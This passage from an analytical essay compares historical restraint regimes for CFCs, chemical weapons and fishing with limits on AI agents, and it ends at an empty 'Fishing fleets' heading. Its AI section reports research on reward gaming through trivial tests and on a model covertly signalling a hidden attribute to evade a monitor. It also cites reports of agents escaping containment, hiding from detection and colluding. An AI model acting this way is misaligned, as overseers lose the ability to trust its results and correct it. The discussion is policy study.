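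The alternatives chloropicrin and 1,3-dichloropropene each control a narrower range of pests, and California limited how much of the second farmers could apply in any one area because it may cause cancer. Methyl iodide came closest to a direct replacement, but it was so toxic that its maker withdrew it from the American market in 2012 after protests and a lawsuit. The sociologist Brian Gareau has argued that the exemptions also protected an influential industry from foreign competitors. The wording made this easier, since growers had plenty of room to dispute whether an alternative was "economically feasible". Poor substitutes delayed the phase-out by a decade or more but did not prevent it, and the American exemption had shrunk to a few hundred tonnes by its last year.

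### Chemical weapons and conventional arms

States kept chemical weapons to attack with and to deter enemies from using theirs. They can instead attack with conventional bombs and shells, and deter chemical attacks by threatening to retaliate with conventional or nuclear weapons.

The historian Bret Devereaux has argued that armies that rely on speed, dispersal and cover have little use for gas, because high explosive does more for the same effort. Against troops with masks and suits, gas mostly slows movement, and an attacker then has to cross the same contaminated ground. Its effect also depends on wind and temperature. In the First World War, gas caused about 1.3 million casualties but only about 90,000 deaths, roughly 1% of all military deaths. The German attack at Ypres in April 1915 opened a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line, but the Germans lacked the reserves to exploit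 it, and gas was never again as effective once soldiers had good masks.

The major powers entered the Second World War with stocks of gas, and Germany developed nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but none of them regularly used gas on European battlefields. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked the British military chiefs to assess the use of gas against Germany, leaving morality aside. They advised against it, mainly because Germany would retaliate and gas would hamper the Allied advance in France. Their advice supports the claim that gas had low military value, but it supports the importance of deterrence at least as much.

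The political scientist Richard Price disputes this whole line of reasoning in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). Critics condemned firearms, submarines and many other new weapons as useless or dishonourable, but militaries adopted them anyway. At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed to ban shells that spread asphyxiating gas before anyone had used them in a major war, so experience of their uselessness cannot explain that ban. Price also argues that the stigma made gas less useful, because officers who regarded it as illegitimate did not train with it or plan around it, which left their armies unprepared to use it well.

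The battle of Iwo Jima in 1945 is good evidence for Price's argument. American planners considered gassing the Japanese garrison, which had dug itself into tunnels on an island with no civilians left. Gas might well have worked. President Roosevelt refused, and nearly 7,000 Americans died taking the island. But the war in Europe was not yet over, so fear that gas would spread to other fronts may also have influenced the decision.

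Iraq's war with Iran is good evidence against a strong version of the taboo argument. Between 1983 and 1988 Iraq repeatedly used mustard gas and nerve agents on Iranian infantry who had little protection. The attacks helped Iraq on the battlefield, and other governments did little to punish it. The taboo probably had an effect of its own in countries whose leaders accepted it, and made using chemical weapons more politically damaging for everyone else. But it did not stop Iraq, which badly needed the weapons and expected to get away with using them.

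Syria's government was in a similar position, and its use of gas fits Devereaux's argument. Its opponents held built-up areas, where fighters and families sheltered from bombing in basements. Sarin vapour and chlorine are heavier than air and sink into basements. Few of the people there had masks, and none could retaliate in kind. Chlorine was cheap, and helicopters could drop it in ordinary cylinders. In a 2019 study, Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute counted more than 300 chemical attacks in the war, nearly all by the government, and concluded that they were part of its wider bombing campaign to drive people out of opposition areas. In April 2018, within about a day of a chlorine attack that killed 43 people in Douma, rebels there agreed to leave. Conventional weapons killed far more Syrians than gas did, but they were a poor substitute for gas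 in driving people out.

Static warfare can make gas attractive even to a large army. Ukraine and the United States have accused Russian forces of using riot-control agents, and the more dangerous chloropicrin, to force soldiers out of trenches. The OPCW has confirmed the riot-control agent CS in samples from the front, without assigning blame. (The convention allows police to use riot-control agents but bans them as a method of warfare.)

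### Wild fish

Shoppers have plenty of substitutes for wild fish, including farmed salmon and chicken, but these don't give fishers a reason to stop fishing. A CFC producer could sell CFC substitutes to the same customers, whereas a trawler owner usually can't become a salmon farmer and has already paid for the boat. Wild fish also cost nothing to raise, so fishers pay only to catch them.

Farmed fish lower the price of wild fish, which reduces fishing somewhat. In H. Scott Gordon's 1954 model of an unregulated fishery, boats keep joining until the last one only breaks even, and halving the stock doubles the cost of catching a tonne. Suppose boats break even when the stock is at 20% of its unfished level, while the largest sustainable catch comes at 50%. Competition from farms alone would then have to cut the price of wild fish by 60% to bring the stock back to 50%.

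Suppose instead that a catch limit restores the stock to 50%. Fish are then two and a half times as plentiful, so catching a tonne costs only 40% of its price, and a boat that exceeds its quota keeps the other 60% as profit. If farmed fish then reduce the price by a fifth, the profit on an illegal tonne is still 40% of the original price. The recovery has created a gain from cheating that did not exist at the break-even point, and the substitute only partly offsets it. CFCs were different because restraint by some producers did not make them cheaper for others to make.

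World figures show little sign that farming has replaced fishing. Production of farmed fish and other aquatic animals rose from about 13 million tonnes in 1990 to 94 million in 2022, when it overtook the wild catch for the first time. The wild catch stayed near 90 million tonnes, as a larger and richer population ate the added farmed production. The catch might have risen without fish farms, or fishers might at least have tried harder to raise it, so the flat total does not prove that farming had no effect. But Stefano Longo and colleagues compared countries over several decades and found in 2019 that growth in aquaculture had not substantially displaced wild catches.

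Some fish farms depend on the wild fish they are supposed to spare. Close to a fifth of the wild catch becomes fishmeal and fish oil, much of which is fed to farmed fish. Most bluefin tuna farms fatten young tuna caught at sea.

Fishers can also turn to another species, but this often shifts the damage to that species. Fleets that began catching Patagonian toothfish in the 1990s soon depleted some of its stocks. Switching worked out better in Newfoundland, where many boats turned to crab and shrimp after Canada closed the cod fishery in 1992. Crab and shrimp came to earn more than cod had, but the switch came too late to prevent the cod's collapse.

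### Scores

CFCs only partly meet the condition of having cheap substitutes, despite their reputation. Good substitutes existed from the start for sprays and much wasteful use, but most of the work on replacing CFCs in refrigerants and insulating foams came after the Montreal Protocol was signed, and replacing methyl bromide took much longer.

Chemical weapons also score partial on substitutes, but for a different reason. Well-equipped armies had adequate alternatives long before the convention, so the condition was strong for the states with the largest stockpiles. It was weak for a government attacking unprotected people in shelters, and later improvements in conventional arms have not closed that gap.

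Wild fish meet the cheap-substitute condition only weakly. Consumers can easily eat something else, but almost anyone who already owns a boat still gains from catching one more fish, especially where restraint has worked.

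## The cost of using a bounded AI agent instead of an unbounded one

A firm may find it easy to replace an unbounded agent with a bounded one for some jobs and hard for others, just as CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans and hard to replace in car air conditioners. The difference in value between the two agents is *G*, the gain from dropping the limits, which depends on both the job and the kind of limit. An agent with a capped aim passes over the best plans, one that needs human approval has to wait, one with narrow permissions cannot take on some jobs, and one with a short running time cannot finish long ones.

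### Capped aims

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), devised the quantilizer, which draws at random from the best fraction *q* of a trusted source's plans, so no plan is more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under that source. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm gets better results on average. *when to use quantilization* explains that once the designer has limited how many times likelier any plan may become, the agent does best by raising the top-ranked plans to that limit and dropping the rest.

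A bounded agent therefore gives up the difference in payoff between a typical good plan and the very best one, which depends on how payoffs vary. If payoffs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, no plan pays more than 1. If they instead follow a Pareto law with exponent 1.5 and minimum 1, the share of plans paying more than *x* is 1/*x*^1.5, so one plan in 32 pays more than 10 and one in 1,000 pays more than 100. The best fraction *q* of plans then pays 3/*q*^(2/3) on average.

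| How the agent chooses | Mean payoff, even spread | Mean payoff, Pareto | Most that expected harm can multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the trusted source | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Draws from the best 10% | 0.95 | 14 | 10 |
| Draws from the best 0.1% | 0.9995 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Takes the best of a million plans | Almost 1 | About 27,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the values of plans are spread evenly, an agent that keeps to the best 10% gives up 5% of what the last agent in the table gets, and its limit on harm is 100,000 times as strict. Under the Pareto law, the same agent gives up more than 99.9%, because the rarest plans are thousands of times as valuable as ordinary ones. Much office work resembles the even spread, because an invoice is either right or wrong and a slightly better meeting time is worth very little. Drug discovery and venture investment are probably closer to the Pareto case.

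Using a bounded agent gives up little value where a good-enough plan suffices, but it can give up a lot where the winner takes most of the reward, even if plans are evenly spread in value. Suppose two firms bid for a contract and the firm with the better plan wins all of it. One firm's agent draws at random from the best 10% of plans and the other's from the best 0.1%. The first agent's plans are about 5% worse on average, but it wins only one contest in 200, because it has a 1% chance of drawing a plan from the top 0.1% and then an even chance of winning.

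The guarantee also weakens over a long job. An agent that makes five choices in a row, each from the best 10%, can make a particular sequence 100,000 times as likely as the trusted source would. It could instead choose a whole plan at once, but then it could not adapt along the way. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when the trusted source's ordinary actions tend to turn out very well or very badly.

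In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, are more pessimistic about all limits of this kind. They expect weaker optimization to significantly reduce an agent's performance because it restricts planning everywhere, and they doubt that the benefit will justify the loss. Their view seems right for open-ended research but too pessimistic for tasks like processing invoices.

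### Short horizons and short running times

A developer can also limit how far ahead an agent learns to plan. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a training method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error to increase its total reward over a whole task, so the model can learn to take early steps that make a later reward easier to collect. Under MONA, each step earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later. The overseer judges whether the plan looks sensible without waiting to see how it turns out.

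In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which poor code could pass. Its measured reward was higher than the MONA model's, but its code did worse on tests the researchers had held back. In another experiment, the model summarized loan applications and decided on them from its summaries. The researchers had built the data so that an applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while a monitor penalized any mention of it. The ordinary model learned to covertly signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without that information.

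If the score is a poor measure of the work, a limit can lower the score while improving the work. A buyer who compares agents by their scores would see only the lower score. When the score is accurate, a limit that lowers it also makes the work worse. Farquhar and colleagues cite "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder and later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer is unlikely to have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it.

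The researchers do not recommend MONA for today's systems, because those systems can still do only limited harm through novel strategies. Their experiments are also weak evidence about commercial cost, because both language-model tasks had only two steps and the programming model started with instructions to write bad code so that it had room to improve. When the researchers let the overseer's estimate depend on actual outcomes, the loan model went back to cheating.

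A limit on running time is cruder. It doesn't affect jobs that finish within it, but a longer job is lost unless a person restarts the agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an early statement of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's case for AI that does not act, noted that leading models could match good programmers on jobs of a few hours but not on longer ones, and that developers were working to extend the models' planning so that AI could do more of the work people do. As agents improve, a time limit therefore rules out more useful work. In February 2026 the longest unsupervised runs of Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, lasted a little over 40 minutes, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. A one-hour limit would have interrupted very few runs. Anthropic now promotes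 newer models as practical to leave running for hours.

### Human approval

Human approval takes up a larger share of the total time as agents get faster. Gwern explains this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* with Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speedup when only part of a process gets faster. Suppose a job takes a person 90 minutes, plus 10 minutes for somebody to check it. An agent that works ten times as fast needs 9 minutes, or 19 with the check, so dropping the check makes it about twice as fast. An agent that works a hundred times as fast needs 54 seconds, or almost 11 minutes with the check, so dropping the check makes it 12 times as fast. CFC substitutes became cheaper as firms improved them, but requiring human approval slows agents down by a larger factor as they improve.

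In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) at a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the average developer was making 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. The company's total had roughly tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. After the order to double output, changes labelled as AI's work took about 20% longer to get from a first human review to acceptance than similar-sized changes by the same developers.

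The company never compared agents that needed approval with agents that did not, so these figures do not show what a company loses by requiring approval. They do give some idea of how a firm behaves when approval becomes scarce, since this one went without some of it. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so perhaps the lost reviews were worth little. But He and colleagues caution that counting reversals misses many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on what developers spent on it.

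Claude Code comes closer to a direct comparison. By default, it used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the requests. Auto mode replaces most of these approvals with automatic checks, and business customers who use it ship about 25% more pull requests.

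If the approval requests caused that whole difference, they reduced a team's output by a fifth. The effect is probably smaller, since enthusiastic users are more likely to switch, and Anthropic has a product to sell. The company also found that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. If so, the requests were slowing people down without making them safer, and a substitute for human approval already exists. An agent under automatic checks is still bounded, provided the checks can block its actions.

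Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) provide a second estimate in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data from more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Moving from interactive to autonomous agents therefore took developers from 2.4 to 2.8 times their original output, a gain of about 17%. This is close to Anthropic's figure, though some of the gain may come from other improvements in the newer tools.

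Much less of the extra code reached anyone. MIT Sloan reports that the 180% increase in coding led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, and that new apps did not bring a matching rise in downloads. Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard production function with that elasticity and equal weights,

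*Y* = (½*A*^−3 + ½*H*^−3)^(−1/3),

where *Y* is output, *A* is AI effort and *H* is human effort. If all three start at 1 and *H* stays there, then even unlimited AI effort raises output by only 26%.

As long as people still decide what to build, test it and sell it, limiting the agent only slightly reduces the output of finished products, because a faster agent would mostly be waiting for people. But because people are the bottleneck, firms have the most to gain from automating their work. For a firm that had automated those steps, the loss from requiring approval would be far more than 17%.

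### Narrow permissions

The main drawback of permissions is the time they take to set up. A sandbox isolates an agent's tools so that they cannot do damage elsewhere, and Anthropic calls this safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. The setup time depends on how varied the work is, not on how fast the agent does it. An agent that matches invoices all year needs one set of permissions. A general assistant that books flights in the morning and repairs a spreadsheet in the afternoon needs either broad access or someone to keep changing its permissions. Similarly, Microsoft's draft rule says a model should fail a task if it can only succeed by violating the code, so users lose only those tasks.

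Narrow permissions can also replace more expensive limits. If an agent cannot reach a company's live database, it can work overnight on a test copy without anyone approving each command. Several limits together may therefore cost less than the sum of their separate costs.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* applies the same idea to knowledge. A developer could train a narrow system on synthetic data from one field, leaving out subjects such as persuasion and hacking that might help it escape human control. The system could still outperform any human expert in that field, but it could not draw on ideas from other fields. The paper also warns that several narrow agents with complementary skills might collude.

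### Whether AI needs to act at all

The strictest limit is to build AI that only answers questions and leaves all action to people. Gwern calls such systems tool AIs and gives two reasons why they will lose to agents. The first is economic. People want results more than advice, and the person who carries out the advice slows the work and eventually introduces errors. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as a team, humans at first chose most of the moves. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

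Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to work on a hard question. It can also do anything a tool can by taking no action, so the best agent should at least equal the best tool. But this argument is only about ability. It assumes that an agent can learn when acting is unhelpful, and an agent that has learned this may still act when its developer doesn't want it to.

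Bengio thinks AI can be useful without goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Scientist AI. Its training data would separate facts from people's statements, so that it learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. It would then learn to estimate how likely a claim is to be true, and training would never reward it for what happens after it answers. Separate code would handle actions, and a guardrail would block any that the predictor judged too likely to cause harm.

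The safety argument is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that such predictors should be rare and nothing in the training would favour them. A proof bounds the probability that training produces one, given assumptions about how training works and how rare dangerous predictors are. The proposal specifies what the step that sorts facts from statements must achieve, but does not provide an algorithm for it.

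*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is true, it does not answer Gwern's economic argument, because somebody still has to do the work, however accurate the prediction. LawZero and Gwern do disagree about intelligence. Gwern expects systems that choose their own data to overtake LawZero's Scientist AI, which learns from a fixed body of data.

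The training of today's models gives each side some support. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio says that models see most of their data while learning to imitate text, which is a kind of prediction, and then learn to reason and use tools through reinforcement learning. Prediction provides most of their knowledge, but the skills that make agents worth buying come largely from reinforcement learning.

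The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to. If the separate code queries the predictor thousands of times an hour and takes each action unless the guardrail blocks it, the system is a bounded agent. Its disadvantages compared with an unbounded agent are the delay and the harmless actions that the guardrail blocks by mistake, and these may be quite small. LawZero is working on agentic versions, which the proof does not cover.

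### What users choose

Users' behaviour so far supports Gwern's economic argument. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects that coding agents work on has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week on it. They also give it more freedom with experience. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those who have done 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But Digital Watch notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong. They seem to want fewer questions while still being able to stop the agent, which most kinds of limit allow.

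These are mostly people doing technical work, who can usually undo a bad change. A consumer whose agent sends an embarrassing email or buys the wrong flight may not be able to. That might make consumers more cautious, but they also have less time and skill for checking. A proactive agent, meaning one that acts before its user asks, is attractive because it saves the user's attention. Making the user approve every step would remove most of its value, whereas a monthly spending cap would remove very little.

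### Accidents and liability

Limits can also save money by preventing accidents. In September 2026 Bengio described recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated on goals nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks. He expects this behaviour to become more severe as agents become more capable, unless developers change how they train them.

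Whether a limit on an AI agent is worth its cost depends largely on who pays for the damage. Suppose an agent does work worth $100,000 a year, and a limit costs a fifth of that, or $20,000. If the limit reduces the yearly chance of a serious accident from 1% to 0.1%, it saves an average of 0.9% of the damage each year. That is $9,000 for a $1 million accident, which is less than the limit costs, and $90,000 for a $10 million accident, which is more. But if the agent's user would pay only a fifth of the $10 million, the limit saves the user $18,000 a year, so the user does slightly better without it.

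The quantilizer gives a more extreme result. If the payoffs are again Pareto, and the trusted source's plans cause an expected harm of 0.2 that the agent multiplies by the full 1/*q*, an owner who pays for all of the harm earns 3/*q*^(2/3) − 0.2/*q*. That owner's best choice of *q* is 0.1%, which brings in 300 and requires paying 200 for harm. An owner who pays for only a tenth of the harm would choose a *q* of one in a million, bringing in 30,000 and paying 20,000, while everyone else suffers harm of 180,000. Whether the law and the market make developers bear more of the harm is a separate question from how much the limit reduces the payoff.

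Even firms that bear their own losses sometimes operate without cheap limits on their software. In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes when faulty software sent out millions of unintended orders. Gwern attributes this to competition, since no high-speed trader can put many people in the loop and remain competitive. That explains well why nobody approved each order, but not why the software had no automatic stop once losses passed a certain level. Such a stop would not have slowed ordinary trades. Regulators later fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls.

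### Scores by type of use

No restraint regime for agents exists yet, so these scores are for the substitutes that would be available when one began. They apply only if others can check the agents' limits.

| Type of use | Cheapest limits | Main cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine office work | Capped aims, narrow permissions | Setting up permissions | Strong |
| Forecasts and advice | No power to act | Little, if a person would decide anyway | Strong |
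| Software development | Sandboxes, automatic checks, a way to interrupt | Perhaps 15–20% of coding output if people approve each step, and less with automatic checks | Partial |
| Proactive personal assistants | Spending caps, permitted contacts | Most of the convenience if users approve each step | Partial |
| Search for rare discoveries | Narrow permissions, compute budgets | Most of the value if the aim is capped | Partial for limits on powers, weak for capped aims |
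| Trading, cyberattack and war | Automatic stops | Speed, and with it the contest | Weak |

Bounded agents only partly meet the substitutes condition, as the replacements for CFCs did. But the uses where the substitute works poorly matter more for AI, because an unbounded agent built for research or cyberattack could also compete with bounded agents for office work. An asthma inhaler that still contained CFCs gave its maker no advantage over the makers of hairspray.

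## Producers of CFCs, chemicals and fish, and why some backed restraint

Twenty firms are easier to inspect and negotiate with than 4,000, but they can also organise against a rule more easily. Having few producers therefore helps restraint only if they profit from complying.

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in 1965. Suppose a rule would cost five equal firms $100 million a year and save 100 million people $2 each. Each firm would lose $20 million, so it has good reason to spend heavily on lobbying. Nobody will hire a lobbyist over $2, even though the public would gain twice what the firms would lose. Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, expect rules of this kind to be unstable, and expect rules to last when the regulated firms benefit and the costs are spread thinly over everyone else. They suggest that governments can compensate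 potential losers to give them a similar reason for support.

Leaded petrol shows how long a concentrated industry can delay restrictions on its product. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines from knocking. For more than two decades it was the only American seller. Several workers died of lead poisoning in the first two years, but a government committee found no good grounds for a ban and asked for more research. An industry-funded laboratory did most of that research for about 40 years. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s, and road vehicles could use it until 1996. By then General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, supported unleaded petrol because lead ruins catalytic converters.

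### The market for CFCs

At least 15 countries made CFCs in the mid-1980s: the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico, Brazil, Australia, India, the Soviet Union and seven members of the European Economic Community (EEC). UNEP's *Background Factual Papers on Current Production Capacity, Use, Emissions, Trade*, prepared for a 1986 workshop, drew on figures that 21 manufacturers reported to an American trade association. Those firms probably accounted for more than 80% of the world's output of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two main types. The largest known gap was the Soviet Union, which had stopped supplying figures in the 1970s. Governments knew much less than the firms did. UNEP sent them more than 170 requests for data and received 18 replies.

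DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), it had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s. Its shares were similar in the mid-1980s, when it accounted for roughly half of American production (MIT Technology Review, *Remembering the Montreal Protocol*, 2007) and 20% to 25% of the world's (Montague, newsletter of December 1986).

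The industry estimated that about 5,000 American businesses used CFCs. According to GAO's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the EPA gave existing producers and importers quotas based on their 1986 volumes, so it did not have to police every user. Users competed for what these companies sold.

### How DuPont changed its position

In 1975 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better science, and warned that industries tied to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. The United States banned CFCs in aerosol sprays anyway. Demand fell, leaving American producers with excess capacity, and the real price of CFCs did not rise for more than a decade. European governments rejected a similar ban, so European producers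 went on selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20% of the global market because the United States had acted alone.

When the EPA proposed wider limits on CFCs in 1980, DuPont helped organise producers and users into a lobby called the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. The pressure soon eased because the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules, and scientific reports in 1982 and 1983 cut the forecast loss of ozone from 10–15% to 2–4%. DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes, on which it had spent some $70 million, according to Falkner in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

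British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence and found that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. Senior managers agreed that production should stay at its existing level. In September DuPont announced its support for a protocol "to limit world-wide CFC emissions", and it revived its research on substitutes that year. It still wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the EPA wanted ten.

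DuPont's last change of position took less than three weeks. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. *Du Pont*, Greenpeace's hostile history of the company, quotes the letter. On 15 March an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that the yearly average of ozone over the northern middle latitudes had fallen by 1.7% to 3% between 1969 and 1986, with winter losses of up to about 6%. On 24 March DuPont told the EPA that it would stop making the regulated CFCs once substitutes were available, with a target date of 2000.

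### Profit, regulation and science as motives

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont backed limits largely because it expected to make more money from substitutes. CFCs had become a cheap bulk product with thin margins. DuPont expected the replacements to sell for five to ten times as much, and few firms had the engineering skill or the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to make them. UNEP expected new chemicals to meet 40% of former CFC demand. At those prices, that share would bring in two to four times as much revenue as CFCs had, though production would also cost more. Customers would not pay such prices while they could still buy CFCs, so the substitutes would have a market only if governments restricted CFCs.

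Much of this was already true in the early 1980s, when DuPont shelved its research, so expected profit alone cannot explain the change in 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe accept this and treat the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation as necessary too. The profits also fell short of DuPont's hopes. Electronics firms, which bought its most profitable CFC, switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards altogether. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and set an eventual ban on HCFC-22, one of the main substitutes. But DuPont based its decision on the profits it expected, so the shortfall is only weak evidence against the argument.

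The threat of regulation was quite specific. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA in 1984, and GAO reports that the settlement gave the agency until 1 December 1987 to propose rules on CFCs or explain why none were needed. Steed and the Alliance's director believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont was therefore weighing a treaty against rules that would bind only American producers, and it had already seen European rivals gain from the ban on sprays. Its support for the protocol depended on assurances that the treaty would give those rivals no advantage.

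DuPont said it acted because of the science. One of its executives told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. This account fits the dates better for 1988 than for 1986, when scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine caused the ozone hole. McFarland was the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel, so when Heckert wrote to the senators, somebody at DuPont presumably knew roughly what the panel would report.

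Falkner points out that the panel's findings did not require a particular policy. DuPont could have gone on defending the protocol's 50% cut, as most industrial users of CFCs did. It moved first because it hoped to influence the terms of a complete phase-out. Governments had no research programmes of their own for substitutes, so they relied on the producers to tell them what was feasible. Falkner calls this "technological power", and argues that conflict between firms limited it. The producers kept most of their influence over refrigeration companies, which worked closely with them, but lost it over electronics firms, which found their own solutions. World consumption of CFC-113, the main cleaning solvent, fell by more than half between 1988 and 1992.

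The threat of regulation seems to best explain the timing of DuPont's shift in 1986, and the expected profits explain why it could give way so readily. New science probably mattered more in 1988, partly because it made stricter rules likely. The evidence doesn't cleanly separate these motives, because much of it comes from DuPont's own officials.

### European producers

European producers had more to lose. The EEC's firms made 46% of reported world output in 1984, while the American share of world production had fallen from over 70% in the early 1960s to 34%. According to UNEP, sprays accounted for 53% of sales of the two main CFCs inside the EEC, compared with 22% elsewhere. This mattered because a spray maker that gave up CFCs could switch to butane, whereas a refrigerator maker would probably buy another product from a chemical company. European firms still had their spray business when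 DuPont had already lost its American one.

European producers also had spare capacity. In the early talks, European governments favoured a limit on capacity, which the EEC had already adopted. EEC factories were running at 67% of their declared capacity, so output could have grown by almost half without breaking the limit. Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that the European position rested largely on data and arguments from Britain's ICI, France's Atochem and Germany's Hoechst. He was hardly neutral, having bargained against the Europeans, but the production figures support the charge of self-interest.

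Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. Hoechst changed its position sooner than most producers once the treaty existed. CFCs brought in only about 0.5% of its turnover, it was moving out of cheap bulk chemicals anyway, and German campaigners were giving it bad publicity. It endorsed a phase-out in December 1988, and the following April it set a target of 1995. Then, much as DuPont had, it asked its government to seek the same rules for its competitors. Falkner credits this shift with helping Germany overcome British and French resistance within the EEC.

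Smaller producers, especially in developing countries, had no such prospects. They lacked the technology to make the new chemicals, so a phase-out meant losing their business.

### Arsenals and chemical factories

Only eight states have declared chemical weapons stockpiles under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Russia and the United States held more than nine-tenths of the total. Both had started to give up their chemical weapons before the treaty was finished. In 1990 they agreed to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. The next year President George H. W. Bush dropped an American demand to keep a small reserve until every state capable of making the weapons had joined. Because the two governments had other ways to fight and deter, the benefit of disarming other states outweighed the loss of their own stockpiles.

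Some weaker states have not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Egypt refuses to join while Israel keeps its nuclear weapons, and Israel has signed the convention but never ratified it. North Korea has done neither, and South Korea's government estimates that the North holds 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons.

The civilian chemical industry is a much larger group. Around 5,000 plants are open to inspection under the convention because they make or use chemicals that could contribute to a weapon, or because the plants themselves could be adapted to make one. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient in some inks and dyes, but a chemist can turn it into mustard gas in a single step.

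In the 1920s the American chemical industry opposed limits on chemical weapons. It was young, it wanted protection from German competitors, and it had argued that the country needed a strong dye industry to make gas in wartime. When the Senate considered the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons, chemists and manufacturers joined the army's Chemical Warfare Service and veterans' groups in opposing it. The Senate put off a vote in 1926, and the United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975.

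By the 1980s a connection with poison gas was a liability for chemical companies. Western companies had supplied chemicals and equipment to Iraq's weapons programme, and a German firm had helped Libya build a weapons plant. In 1989 the American company Alcolac pleaded guilty to illegal exports of thiodiglycol, some of which had gone to Iran. Governments were already tightening export controls, so companies could expect more regulation with or without a treaty. Trade associations from the United States, Europe and Japan advised the negotiators in Geneva, and some companies let officials hold trial inspections at their plants.

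In return, chemical companies helped to shape the inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on protecting confidential information, and its quantity thresholds exempt plants that handle small amounts. Under "managed access", a company can cover equipment or switch off computer screens if it satisfies the inspectors in another way. Companies also gained a way to show that their business was legitimate. By 1997, when the US Senate debated ratification, the industry was lobbying for the treaty. It warned that staying out could cost it $600 million a year in exports, because members would restrict trade with non-members, though this figure was the lobby's own estimate.

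American drug companies were much less willing to accept inspections for biological weapons, since they feared losing valuable strains and production secrets. The United States rejected a proposed inspection agreement in 2001, partly because of industry opposition and partly because the government doubted that the inspections would catch anyone.

### Fishing fleets

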